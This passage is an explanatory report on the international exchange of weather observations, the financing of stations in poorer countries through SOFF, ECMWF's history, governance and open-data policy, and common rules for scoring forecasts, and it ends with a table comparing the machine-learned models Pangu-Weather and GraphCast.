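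These percentages understate how much data the network supplies. A country that needs 28 stations and runs 27 perfectly does not comply, and neither does one whose stations all report only every three hours, yet a forecasting centre can use nearly everything both of them send. Station counts are a better measure of what reaches the models, but they are also low where the need is greatest. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9 per cent of the required surface stations and 13 per cent of the required balloon stations report to the standard, according to a WMO baseline cited in SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026).

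The share of members with at least one station that meets the standard rose from 37 per cent in May 2023 to about half in May 2025, and the number of such stations in the least developed countries rose from 21 to 71. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of surface stations that share data worldwide grew by 18 per cent, and the daily number of surface observations by 66 per cent. WMO attributes the gains to its data policy, new exchange technology, and automatic stations, which report more often than human observers can.

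WMO also reports that the average number of daily reports per station rose by 67 per cent, but if observations grew by 66 per cent and stations by 18 per cent, it should have risen by about 40 per cent ($1.66/1.18\approx1.40$). WMO may have averaged over a different set of stations. Either way, much of the growth in observations came from existing stations reporting more often, which does less to fill gaps in coverage than new stations would.

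Weather stations in the Pacific share far fewer climate reports than they are supposed to. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that coordinates climate observations, expects a monthly summary from each of 40 stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories, or 480 a year. GCOS (2026) counted 246 between April 2025 and March 2026, which is 51 per cent. A station with a missing summary may still have sent its hourly readings, because someone has to compile and send the summary separately.

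Some apparent failures are errors in the records. In *GBON compliance*, an exchange on a WMO forum (Oakley and Suaya), the manager of a GCOS network discusses a balloon station that is missing from the GBON monitoring charts, although separate statistics from the German weather service showed that it had reported continuously from 2024 to September 2025. In another case, he suspected that someone had entered the wrong setting in the station's description. Such errors could make the official figures somewhat too low, but they can't account for a gap as large as the one in the poorest countries.

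The reasons for that gap are mostly practical, as some weather services lack the means to meet a "shall" requirement. WMO describes networks with broken instruments, too few technicians and irregular calibration. Nearly a third of members report having no money to improve their equipment or services. About 12 per cent have internet connections slower than 10 megabits a second, which limits how much data they can exchange in real time.

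### Paying poorer countries to observe

Richer countries have a selfish reason to help poorer ones pay for their stations. Suppose that one of the ten countries in the example cannot afford its stations, which cost 4 a year. The other nine then lose 1 each, or 9 in total. If they paid the 4 between them, they would be 5 better off as a group. But each would prefer the other eight to pay.

The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) is a UN fund that collects such payments. It started work in July 2022 and concentrates on the least developed countries and small island states. In the first phase, an experienced weather service compares a country's stations with the GBON standard and helps it plan how to fill the gaps. Finland advises Bhutan and Ethiopia, for instance, and Nigeria advises Burkina Faso, Liberia, Niger and Somalia. In the investment phase, SOFF pays for new stations,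 repairs and training, usually through a development bank or a UN agency. In a later compliance phase, it will contribute to running costs as long as the data keep arriving.

Donors have often paid for equipment and left the recipient to maintain it. Paying for the data a country delivers gives it a reason to keep its stations working, and donors can verify delivery. But SOFF has not yet shown that this works over many years, because most of its countries are still planning or building.

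By April 2026 the fund was supporting 61 countries, 23 of which had reached the investment phase, with $126 million approved. SOFF reports some early results. Rwanda, for example, went from one surface station that met the standard to four. SOFF also describes obstacles. In Mozambique, a planned station site turned out to be in the shadow of a 15-metre building, which would have spoiled the readings. In the Pacific, crews had to clear unexploded munitions from the Second World War before they could build. Floods damaged existing stations in Cabo Verde in August 2025.

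Money is now the main constraint. Twelve funders had pledged $152.5 million by April 2026, and SOFF says it needs another $150 million by 2027 for countries that are ready to invest. In February 2025 its steering committee postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia for lack of funds and approved them only a year later. More than 100 countries have asked for help.

| Funder | Pledge, in millions of US dollars |
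|---|---:|
| Norway | 29.2 |
| Belgium | 21.4 |
| Netherlands | 20.5 |
| Ireland | 20.2 |
| Nordic Development Fund | 16.4 |
| United States | 13.3 |
| Spain | 9.0 |
| Denmark | 7.3 |
| Austria | 6.2 |
| Finland | 5.9 |
| Iceland | 2.4 |
| Canada | 0.7 |

Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland account for 60 per cent of the total. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and China are not on the list, although the German, British and Chinese weather services advise recipient countries. This is roughly consistent with the example, because a large economy receives the extra observations whether it pays or not. Some of the absent countries may also support observations abroad in ways the list does not count.

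The sums are small compared with the expected return. In 2021 WMO estimated that a complete GBON would bring economic benefits of more than $5 billion a year from better forecasts alone, and called the estimate conservative. Even a tenth of that would be more than three times the missing $150 million every year, though SOFF's money covers only part of the network and stations also cost money to run.

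SOFF is trying to raise money sooner through a bond. Private investors would provide cash upfront, and donors would repay them over many years, with contributions that depend on independently verified results. The aim is a fivefold increase in the weather and climate data that countries share internationally. SOFF announced the bond at the UN climate conference in November 2025, but by April 2026 it was still working on the legal entity that would issue it.

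### Observations lost to war and budget cuts

War removes the reasons governments have for sharing weather data. A government at war is worse off when its enemy forecasts better, and it cannot count on future cooperation in return for what it shares now. In September 1939 Britain stopped publishing weather forecasts, and the warring states began to encrypt their weather reports. Germany lost access to observations from the western Atlantic, where much of Europe's weather comes from. It sent out weather ships, and in October 1943 the crew of a German submarine secretly set up an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador.

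East and West exchanged weather data throughout the Cold War, so hostility alone does not end the exchange. It probably continued because neither side was planning an operation for the following week that depended on the other not knowing the weather. If a government were planning such an operation again, the 2021 policy would be a weak obstacle to withholding data, because it acknowledges governments' right to choose what they release.

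Conflict also prevents observations, even where nobody is trying to withhold data. SOFF counts seven reporting surface stations across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, presumably by the strict GBON standard. Staff leave, power fails and replacement parts do not arrive. Even generous funding can do little until technicians can reach the sites safely.

Rich countries at peace can also lose observations through budget decisions, as the United States did with its balloon cuts of March 2025. A site that launches only one balloon a day no longer meets the GBON standard of two a day. But at 500-kilometre spacing, the United States needs only about 37 balloon stations to cover its roughly 9.1 million square kilometres of land. It could close a third of its nearly 100 sites and still comply, as long as the rest were in the right places.

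GBON therefore protects only a minimum, and much of the data forecasters use is above it. A country with a dense network can make large cuts without breaking any rule, even though other countries rely on the extra data. WMO can ask the country to reconsider. The measured effect on forecasts is often small while other systems fill in, so each cut is easier to defend in a budget debate than several cuts together.

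Those other systems are under pressure too. GCOS (2025) warned governments at the UN climate talks of shrinking ground networks, doubts about replacements for current satellites, and barriers to data access. WMO counts a growing number of stations, but this can be consistent with the warning because adding an automatic surface station costs much less than replacing a balloon station or a satellite.

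### Commercial satellite data

Companies now sell some observations that only governments used to make. The American company Spire operates small satellites that pick up signals from navigation satellites after the signals have passed through the atmosphere. How much the air bends the signals depends on its temperature and humidity, so Spire can derive vertical profiles similar to those from weather balloons, even over the open ocean. The American ocean and weather agency, NOAA, and the European weather satellite organisation, EUMETSAT, have both bought such data.

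A weather service can share readings from its own balloons with anyone, but when it buys data, the contract may allow it to share them only with certain partners or after a delay. A one-day delay makes little difference to climate research but makes the data nearly useless for starting a forecast.

A company that sells satellite data has a sound reason to restrict sharing. Suppose its data are worth 1 a year to each of ten countries, and it needs 6 a year to keep its satellites running. If its licences forbid sharing, it can charge each country 0.7 and earn 7. If the first country to buy the data may pass them to the other nine, the company has only one customer and must charge that country at least 6 for data worth 1 to it. No country would buy at that price, so the company could not keep its satellites running and nobody would get the data.

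Such licences can conflict with the Unified Data Policy. Before the vote in 2021, WMO explained that the duty to share core data would also cover data that public bodies acquire from other sources. A weather service that buys core data under a licence forbidding sharing cannot comply with both the licence and the policy. It can avoid the conflict by paying for wider rights. WMO could also leave a commercial product in the recommended category, where conditions are allowed, but then a growing part of the observing system might fall outside the free exchange. The Congress anticipated the problem and asked WMO's secretariat for guidance on how public providers and private users should deal with each other, to preserve the publicly funded exchange.

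This choice matters more as companies replace government satellites. Restricted licences suit countries that can each afford to pay, but exclude those that cannot. In the example, the ten countries could instead buy the data together for 0.6 each and share them freely, if enough of them agreed to pay.

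## ECMWF: how European states run one forecasting centre together

In the 1970s, European states jointly paid for a computer and the scientists to run global forecasts on it. They received observations free through the World Weather Watch, but few of them could afford on their own the computer and research staff needed to turn those observations into a forecast for the following week.

### Why governments wanted one centre

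The idea for ECMWF came from politicians, although weather services usually drew up their own plans and then asked for money, according to ECMWF's *Meteorology is international*. The six countries of the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), worried in the 1960s that they were doing too little applied research. In October 1967 their ministers ordered a study of possible joint work in six fields, including meteorology, and asked for reports within four months. They also wanted other European states to be able to take part.

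Meteorologists settled on medium-range forecasts, which cover roughly four to ten days ahead. Erich Süssenberger, the first President of ECMWF, later recalled that every national weather service cared about this problem but that it was one "they could not realise alone" (ECMWF, 2015).

A group under Heinz Reiser delivered the project study in August 1971. It found little published evidence on what medium-range forecasts were worth, so it held 156 interviews in 15 countries with people in farming, construction, energy, transport and other trades that depend on the weather. The group estimated the gain from these forecasts at 200 million units of account a year, or about £87 million at the January 1972 exchange rate. The centre would cost nearly 20 million units over its first five years and then 7.5 million a year.

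ECMWF puts the ratio of costs to benefits at about 1 to 25 in one account and at 1 to 20 in another. The second figure may include the setup cost. Dividing the yearly benefit of 200 million by the yearly cost of 7.5 million gives nearly 27, and adding the initial 20 million, spread over ten years, to the costs lowers this to 21.

Neither figure is reliable. The people interviewed were guessing how they would use forecasts that did not yet exist. The study also assumed that a six-day forecast from the centre would be about as good as the best two-day forecast then available in western Europe. This was probably optimistic for the early years, since ECMWF's five-day forecasts took about three decades to become as accurate as its first three-day forecasts. But even a tenth of the expected gain would have been more than twice the running cost.

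A good ratio shows that somebody should build a centre, not that states should share one. The case for sharing becomes clearer from the provisional scale of contributions annexed to the Convention, the treaty that founded ECMWF. If each country's gain is proportional to its share on that scale, the figures in millions of units of account a year are:

| Country | Share of contributions | Gain from forecasts | Cost of joining | Cost of its own centre |
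|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| West Germany | 21.12% | 42.2 | 1.58 | 7.5 |
| Netherlands | 3.92% | 7.8 | 0.29 | 7.5 |
| Ireland | 0.50% | 1.0 | 0.04 | 7.5 |

Ireland would have lost heavily on a centre of its own. A country needed a share above 3.75 per cent for its own centre to break even, and only seven of the 19 countries on the scale had a share that large. West Germany could have justified its own centre but saved nearly four-fifths of the cost by joining. The calculation is crude, because a country acting alone might have built something smaller, but it shows why both large and small states had reason to sign. The preamble of ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) gives the same reason in general terms, that the work needs resources "exceeding those normally practicable at national level".

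Fifteen states signed the original Convention on 11 October 1973, and Austria signed the following January. The treaty could take effect only once two-thirds of the signatories had ratified it, including Britain as the host, and only if those states accounted for at least 80 per cent of contributions. According to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention establishing the European Centre for medium-range weather forecasts*, West Germany's ratification in September 1975 brought the total to twelve states and 81.1 per cent, and the Convention came into force on 1 November. Italy, with nearly 12 per cent, did not ratify until 1977. Without Yugoslavia's 1.65 per cent, the other eleven states would have fallen just short of the 80 per cent required.

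Several countries offered a site, and the members chose Reading in England, which had a university and was close to the British weather service. ECMWF made its first real-time forecast for the opening of the building on 15 June 1979 and began operational forecasts, up to ten days ahead, on 1 August. It ran them five days a week at first, then daily from August 1980, according to ECMWF's *History*. Most weather services received the early charts by post.

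### Members, votes and money

ECMWF now has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states. It has never been part of the EU, and its members include Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Serbia and Türkiye. Co-operating states, such as Hungary, Israel and Morocco, pay contributions and receive the forecasts, but have no seat on the governing Council and no right to computer time.

The original Convention admitted only states that had taken part in drafting it. The Council agreed to change this in April 2005, but amendments need written acceptance from every member, and this one did not take effect until June 2010. Iceland, Slovenia, Serbia, Croatia and Estonia have joined since, as ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* records. A new member pays an extra sum towards what the others have already spent, and the existing members' contributions normally fall by the same amount. Without this payment, a state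 could save money by waiting to join until the expensive early years were over.

Each member state has one vote on the Council and sends up to two representatives, one of whom should come from its weather service. The Council can adopt the budget, the work programme or the rules for distributing forecasts only if two-thirds of the states voting are in favour and those in favour provide two-thirds of the contributions.

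Under the 1973 scale, the four largest contributors paid 69 per cent, enough to meet the money test, but four of 19 states were too few to meet the test of numbers. The other 15 were numerous enough but paid only 31 per cent, so neither group could adopt a budget without support from the other. No single state's contribution was large enough to block a budget, but West Germany and France together paid 41 per cent, which was enough.

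The Council must be unanimous to admit a member or move the headquarters. Appointing the Director-General, who runs the centre, takes the votes of two-thirds of the states, whatever each state contributes to the budget. If members fail to agree a budget, the centre can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so a dispute does not stop the forecasts.

Contributions follow national income. If $C$ is the total that members must pay and $Y_i$ is the average gross national income of country $i$ over the last three years with statistics, its contribution is

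$$c_i=C\,\frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

According to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024*, member and co-operating states contributed £62.7 million that year. The accounts do not list the amounts by country, but national incomes allow a rough estimate. Germany, with about a fifth of the members' combined income, would have paid about £12.5 million, and Iceland, with a little over a thousandth, about £80,000. Both figures are slightly too high, because co-operating states paid part of the total. The Council revises the scale of contributions every three years and can temporarily reduce a state's contribution in special circumstances, particularly if its income per person is low.

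A formula sets each country's share, so members don't have to bargain over it, though they can still argue about the total. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined.

A state that gives notice to leave in 2027 remains a member until the end of 2029, must help pay for commitments that the centre makes before then, and gives up its claim to the centre's assets. Under the Convention, the centre closes if departures raise the remaining members' contributions by a fifth, unless the Council votes to continue. When a state with share $s$ leaves, the others must pay $1/(1-s)$ times as much, so the clause applies once $s$ reaches one-sixth. Iceland's departure would barely change the others' contributions, but Germany's would probably trigger the clause.

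### Staff, computer time and the work left to national services

ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 578 staff. The Convention requires the centre to recruit on personal qualifications and forbids it to reserve posts for any nationality. International bodies often divide jobs among the countries that fund them. Doing so at ECMWF would make it harder to hire the best specialist in, say, satellite data. Staff may not take instructions from any government. National services can lend employees to the centre for a fixed period.

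Members also receive a quarter of the computer's capacity for their own work. The machine can make about 30 million billion calculations a second, so a quarter of it is equivalent to a large supercomputer. A researcher in a small country can use this share to test a regional climate model that no computer in that country could run. Members can use the centre's weather forecasting software without paying for a licence. Nearly 2,000 people from member and co-operating states attended the centre's training courses in 2025.

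National services remain responsible for issuing forecasts to the public. Suppose ECMWF's ensemble shows a storm that may reach Denmark in five days. The Danish service compares the forecast with other models, decides what to tell the public, and follows the storm in more detail as it approaches. For the last two days or so, the service can use a regional model with a finer grid. Its forecasters know which harbours flood in a north-westerly wind, and they decide when to issue a warning.

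This division made the centre easier for weather services to accept, because the centre took on a job that most of them had never been able to do. Britain, France and Germany, which have the largest services, still run global models of their own, partly because they want forecasts for the next few days on their own schedule. Pooling therefore left some duplication in Europe, and these countries save less than the four-fifths that the table of costs suggests.

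### How a change reaches the daily forecast

ECMWF's researchers and forecasting staff work on the same system, which the centre upgrades about once a year in numbered versions called cycles. Suppose a scientist thinks the model produces thunderstorms too early in the day. She changes the relevant code and reruns forecasts for several past months, usually covering a summer and a winter, then compares their scores with the unchanged model's for the same dates.

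If the change helps, ECMWF combines it with other successful changes in a test version, because improvements can interfere with each other. It then runs the test version every day beside the live system, with current observations going into both, while users continue to rely on the live forecasts. National services get test data so that they can check their software and look for problems in their own region. If the test version scores well enough, it replaces the live one on an announced date. Otherwise the developers fix it or remove the change that caused the problem.

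Running both versions on the same dates makes small improvements visible. Some weeks are much harder to forecast than others, and a comparison of one winter with the next would mostly measure the weather. Let $d_t$ be the new version's error minus the old version's on date $t$. If the dates are independent, the average difference over $n$ dates has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

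where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the daily differences. Suppose the new version is 1 per cent better on average, and $s_d$ is 6 per cent. Over 200 dates the standard error is 0.42 per cent, so the improvement is 2.4 times as large and unlikely to be luck.

Suppose ECMWF had scored the old version in one winter and the new one in another. If errors vary by 30 per cent from date to date, the standard error of the difference is $30\sqrt{2/200}$, or 3 per cent, so an improvement of 1 per cent would be too small to detect. Real tests are harder because the weather on one day resembles the weather on the day before, so 200 consecutive dates contain less information than 200 independent ones.

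The scores can also conflict. A candidate may improve forecasts of upper-air winds but make rainfall forecasts slightly worse, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. The national services have a say through their representatives on ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, who review forecast accuracy every year. They also pay for the centre and have to use what it produces.

Most cycles bring modest gains, but some bring large ones. After Cycle 49r1's first full year in use, ECMWF credited it with the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. During 2025 its scientists prepared another upgrade for May 2026 that changes how the system handles heavy rain, sea ice and waves. They also began trials of EarthCARE cloud data. The centre ran a similar trial of its machine-learned model, which produced forecasts in real time from 2023, more than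 a year before it became operational.

### EU money and three sites

State contributions no longer provide most of ECMWF's income. The 2024 accounts give the following figures, leaving out an internal tax on salaries that the centre both pays and receives:

| Source of income | 2023, £ million | 2024, £ million | Share in 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Member and co-operating states | 62.5 | 62.7 | 36% |
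| External funding | 71.2 | 82.3 | 48% |
| Sales of forecasts and data | 13.7 | 12.6 | 7% |
| Other | 9.4 | 15.0 | 9% |
| Total | 156.8 | 172.6 | 100% |

Most of the external money comes from two EU programmes. ECMWF has run the climate and atmosphere services of Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, since 2014. It also helps build Destination Earth, a set of detailed computer simulations of the planet. The two programmes brought in about £71 million in 2024, or 41 per cent of income. ECMWF passed about £41 million of this on to contractors, so its own work depends less on the EU than it appears to in the table.

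ECMWF's *Member States* describes state contributions as the main source of the annual budget. This is still true of ECMWF's core activities, for which state contributions made up 69 per cent of revenue in 2024.

Outside funding lets the centre employ more scientists without asking members for more money. It also gives a body with no vote on the Council some influence over what the centre does. The Convention limits this influence by requiring that an outside project fit the centre's purposes, that the funder bear its cost, and that the Council approve it by two-thirds of both member states and financial contributions. The Council could in theory refuse £71 million, but it would find that hard once more than 200 people worked in an office devoted largely to EU projects. The agreement for the Copernicus services runs to the end of 2028.

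Britain remained a member of ECMWF after leaving the EU in January 2020, because the two memberships are separate. But ECMWF's EU-funded work needed to be based inside the EU, so in December 2020 the member states chose Bonn for a new office after a competition between possible hosts. The first staff arrived in July 2021. By 2025, 222 people worked in Bonn, compared with 305 in Reading and 51 in Bologna, where the centre keeps its supercomputer and archive.

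The Council chose the Bologna site in June 2017, a year after Britain voted to leave the EU, but mainly because larger computers needed more room and power than Reading could offer.

The centre's location has always been partly a political matter, because the host gains skilled jobs and local spending and could try to use its position to pressure the centre. ECMWF's property and income are therefore exempt from the host's direct taxes, which would otherwise transfer money from the other members to the host. The centre is also immune from the jurisdiction of national courts, so that no member's law takes precedence over the others'.

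These protections leave the host with some power. Moving the headquarters requires a unanimous vote, so Britain can block a move from Reading. The host governments also provide the premises. The current British agreement expires in 2029, and the centre plans to move into a new building on the university's campus in 2027. Italy has provided its site free for an initial 25 years.

After Brexit, the members added a site and kept the headquarters where it was. This avoided a fight over moving it, but the centre now has to run three offices with its staff split between them. But the split also means that a government in a dispute with ECMWF no longer has the whole organisation on its territory.

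### From selling forecasts to open data

The Convention gives ECMWF exclusive ownership of what it produces, and for most of its history the centre used this right to charge customers other than its member states and their weather services. Its licences could be very specific. The *Licence Agreement for the Supply of European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2024), which the British Met Office administered, covered 50 forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal level, up to 46 days ahead, for one rectangle of Europe. In May 2025, ECMWF's *Who we are* still offered businesses a catalogue of forecasts to buy.

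In October 2025 the centre opened its entire catalogue of real-time data under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may now reuse and sell the forecasts if they name the source. A start-up in Nairobi can build a service for farmers on the same forecasts that a German energy trader uses, without negotiating a contract.

One objection to the open licence is that European taxpayers now subsidise companies all over the world. Sales brought in £12.6 million in 2024, a fifth of what the states contributed. If members had to replace all of that income, Germany would pay roughly £2.5 million more a year and Iceland £16,000. The real loss is probably smaller, because an open licence still lets ECMWF charge for delivering large volumes of data at high speed.

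ECMWF argues in return that open access has spread the use of its data to more industries and countries. Users downloaded 9.6 petabytes from its free portal in 2025, about half the 19.8 petabytes sent out by its main delivery service. Downloads do not measure economic value, and the centre has not shown that the public gain exceeds the lost sales. But the gain need not be large to do so, because the lost sales are only a few million pounds a year, little compared with the cost of a single severe storm. Much of the gain also goes to companies and households in the states that fund the centre.

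Opening the catalogue also gave members a reason to reconsider their membership, since they could now get the forecasts without paying. Computer time, training and a vote on the centre's direction still go only to members, which gives a small state some reason to keep paying its small bill. Germany would save about £12.5 million a year by leaving, but its departure could close the centre and end the free forecasts. Middle-sized members would be most tempted to free ride, because their bills are noticeable and the centre would survive without them. No member has left in the year since the catalogue opened, but that is too short a time to test the arrangement.

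To further help poorer weather services, ECMWF has since June 2026 given every WMO member's national service free access to a dataset with a grid spacing of about nine kilometres (Parodi, 2026, *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services*). The dataset contains temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and precipitation, and supplies what a country needs to start its own regional model. In 2015, only members of an optional programme could get ECMWF's special runs for regional models. The new dataset grew out of files ECMWF had prepared for countries receiving help from SOFF.

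A licence alone would have helped these countries less, because a service with few staff and a slow connection needs a manageable selection of data in a form its model can read. ECMWF benefits too if the help encourages a country to keep its stations reporting. In experiments that simulated additional stations and balloon soundings, it found that forecast uncertainty could fall by more than 30 per cent in parts of Africa and by up to 20 per cent in the Pacific islands. Some of the improvement spread well beyond those regions.

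### Relying on a single centre

A shared centre concentrates risk. If a fire or a cyberattack stopped the machine in Bologna, 35 countries would lose the same forecast at once. The supercomputer's four separate clusters guard against part of this risk, because the forecast can continue if one fails. Copying everything elsewhere would be expensive. At the end of 2025, the archive held one exabyte of primary data and 0.4 exabytes of mirrored copies.

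The other global models provide a more complete backup. If ECMWF's forecast failed to arrive, the Danish service could use the American or British one. It would lose some accuracy and might have trouble feeding data in an unfamiliar format into its regional model, but it could still issue a forecast. This backup depends on other countries continuing to pay for centres that seem redundant when ECMWF is working normally.

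A wrong forecast that arrives on time can do more harm than a late one, because nothing alerts forecasters to the error. If ECMWF's model places a storm too far south, regional models that take their edge values from it tend to inherit the error. A Belgian and a Dutch forecaster may then see their models agree and take this as confirmation, although both forecasts have the same source. ECMWF's ensemble does not fully solve the problem, because its runs share most of their code and can share its faults. A model built by a different team is a better check.

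Independent centres also try different ideas. If Europe had put all its modellers in Reading in 1975, it could have lost approaches that the Reading group disliked, and ECMWF would have had fewer rivals to compare itself with. The Convention leaves members free to run their own global models, and the largest have done so. This costs Europe more than a single centre would, but it provides a backup and a second forecast to check against the first.

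## Common scores and shared archives of past weather

A second global model is useful as a check only if forecasters know how accurate it is. Published accuracy figures can mislead, because a centre that scores its forecasts on a coarse grid will usually show smaller errors than one that keeps every local detail. WMO members have therefore agreed common rules for scoring, and the main centres exchange their results. Researchers can also use shared archives of old forecasts and past weather. Since 2022, technology companies have used these archives to train models that compete with those of the big centres.

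### One set of rules for rival centres

In its manual for forecasting centres, WMO (2023) requires each global centre to score the forecasts it starts at midnight and midday Universal Time. The centre converts each forecast and the later analysis to a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, about 167 kilometres at the equator, and then compares them at 24-hour steps up to ten days ahead. Grid points are closer together towards the poles, so a point at 60 degrees north counts half as much as one on the equator. The centre reports separate results for nine areas, including the tropics, the two polar regions, and Europe with North Africa.

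The compulsory scores include the mean error, which shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, and the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors. Centres must also report the anomaly correlation, which they all calculate by subtracting the same seasonal averages, because a different set would change the score. NOAA has run its own comparison of global models on a 2.5-degree grid, with averages from 1959 to 1998, so its scores can be used to rank those models but can't be compared with WMO's.

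Even averaging needs a rule. If one forecast has an anomaly correlation of 0.60 and another 0.95, their simple average is 0.775. Under WMO's rule, a centre converts each correlation $r$ into

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then averages the $z$ values and converts the result back, which gives about 0.85. Two centres with identical forecasts could differ by more than 0.07 merely because they averaged differently.

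Every month the centres send their scores to a lead centre. The World Meteorological Congress of 2011 gave ECMWF this role for single forecasts, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, and Japan's weather service does the same job for ensembles. The lead centre archives the scores, publishes charts of them, and supplies the seasonal averages and station lists. It also queries missing or suspicious figures and asks the centres each year what they have changed. ECMWF's instructions for sending in surface scores have included codes for centres in Melbourne, New Delhi, Washington and Moscow.

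ECMWF therefore keeps the scores for a comparison that includes its own forecasts. This is less of a problem because each centre calculates its own scores with published formulas, but readers of the charts still have to trust that every centre applied the rules correctly.

If centres send daily scores, the lead centre can also estimate how much of a difference in scores is due to luck. It draws blocks of three consecutive days at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this many times and takes the middle 90 per cent of the results as the range of uncertainty. It draws blocks instead of single days because neighbouring days resemble each other.

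For surface weather, centres calculate scores for each station separately, and users can combine the scores as they like. Centres adjust forecast temperatures by 0.65 °C for every 100 metres of height difference between the model's ground and the station. If the model's ground is 300 metres higher than the station, the centre adds 1.95 °C to the forecast before scoring it. For rain, centres count how often forecasts matched the station's record on whether the day's total passed 1, 10 or 50 millimetres.

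### What a common score cannot settle

Each centre checks its upper-air forecasts against its own analysis, which may share some of their errors. Let $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_a$ be the typical errors of the forecast and the analysis, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The centre then measures an error of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_a^2-2\rho\,\sigma_f\sigma_a}$$

Suppose a forecast of the 500-hectopascal height has a true error of 20 metres and the analysis has an error of 10. If the two errors are unrelated, a centre that compares the forecast with the analysis measures an error of 22 metres. If their correlation is 0.5, it measures 17. A centre could improve its short-range scores by giving the first guess more weight in the analysis and the observations less, although this might make the analysis worse. The problem shrinks as forecasts get longer. Once the forecast error has grown to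 50 metres and is unrelated to the analysis error, the centre measures 51.

Checking every centre's forecasts against one centre's analysis would favour that centre, so WMO instead requires a second check against a common list of balloon stations, which a lead centre revises every year. But there are few balloons over the oceans, and ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* gives every observation equal weight, so a hemisphere's score mostly reflects places with many stations. WMO also recommends that centres leave out readings their own analysis rejected, some of which may be correct. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, mentions errors of representativeness, which arise because an instrument measures the air at one point while a model value describes a whole grid box.

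A vague forecast can also score better than a definite one. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who picks a town is right half the time and wrong by 20 millimetres in both towns the other half, so the mean squared error is 200. A forecaster who predicts 10 millimetres for both towns always gets 100, although that outcome never happens. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error in two places.

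For ensembles, WMO requires a score that deals with this better, the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=E|X-Y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

Here $Y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are two runs drawn at random from the ensemble, and $E$ is the average. Lower scores are better. If half the runs put the 20 millimetres on one town and half on the other, the first term is 10 and the second is 5, so the score in each town is 5. The vague forecast of 10 millimetres scores 10, so definite forecasts whose spread reflects the real uncertainty score better than a blurred one.

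If a centre sends only an average error, nobody can use it to calculate a new kind of score. For ocean waves, the centres send the forecasts themselves, an approach ECMWF describes as more sustainable and flexible enough for new scores and observations.

### Archives of old forecasts and past weather

TIGGE has archived ensemble forecasts of general weather from about a dozen global centres since October 2006, when it began as part of a WMO research programme. The centres supply their forecasts in a common format, and researchers can download them after a two-day delay. The delay probably made it easier for centres that sold fresh forecasts to take part. Researchers can use the archive to see which centre first warned of a past storm, or to test a new score on years of old forecasts.

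She can also test whether two centres together do better than one. If both have a typical error of $\sigma$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of their forecasts has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two centres' forecasts each have an error of 20 metres, averaging them reduces the error to about 17 metres when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but only to 19.5 metres when it is 0.9. A second centre's forecasts therefore help most when their errors differ from the first's, and researchers can check this only by comparing both sets of forecasts for the same dates.

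Scoring old forecasts also requires a record of the weather that followed. ECMWF's daily analyses are inconsistent over time, because a model upgrade can look like a change in the climate. A reanalysis avoids this by using one fixed system for the whole period. The ERA5 reanalysis uses ECMWF's 2016 model and describes the state of the atmosphere for every hour from 1940 to the present, at 137 levels with a grid spacing of about 30 kilometres. It combines satellite measurements with readings from balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, and anyone can download it from the EU's Copernicus service.

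ERA5 uses the same system throughout, but the observations available to it change over time, so it is less reliable for the decades before satellites, especially over the southern oceans. Riishojgaard and colleagues therefore compared forecasts back to 1950 over Europe and over Australia with New Zealand, where balloon stations made the reanalysis more trustworthy. *WeatherBench 2* warns that ERA5's rainfall sometimes differs greatly from rain gauge measurements, and advises caution with any rainfall score that treats ERA5 as the truth. ERA5's 30-kilometre grid is also too coarse to show a single thunderstorm or a narrow valley.

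ERA5 also uses observations that no forecaster could have had in time. Its analysis for midnight includes readings from 21.00 the previous evening to 09.00, whereas ECMWF's operational analysis includes readings only up to 03.00. The later readings make ERA5 a better record of the past, but they also give forecasts that start from it an unfair advantage.

Other centres also produce reanalyses, and where the reanalyses disagree, none is a safe reference. WMO added reanalysis to its manual in June 2024. A lead centre for reanalysis must put the products of several centres on a common grid and update them within 90 days of the end of each month.

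### Pangu-Weather and GraphCast

ERA5 contains about 342,000 hourly states of the atmosphere for 1979 to 2017. Developers can train a machine-learned weather model on these states without supplying the equations of motion. The model predicts a later state from an earlier one, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

The first groups to try this had trouble comparing their results. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020), in *WeatherBench*, offered them a common dataset taken from ERA5, simple scores, and forecasts from simple and physics-based models to beat. The models that followed worked on coarse grids, in one case of more than five degrees, and did not come close to the physics-based forecasts. By 2023, two models from technology companies had overtaken ECMWF's main single forecast on many scores. *WeatherBench 2* describes how they did it:

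| | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Huawei | Google DeepMind |
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1979–2019 |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° |
| Levels of the atmosphere | 13 | 37 |
| Length of one step | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Training | 16 days on 192 graphics processors | 4 weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips |
| Time to make a forecast | Several seconds | About a minute |

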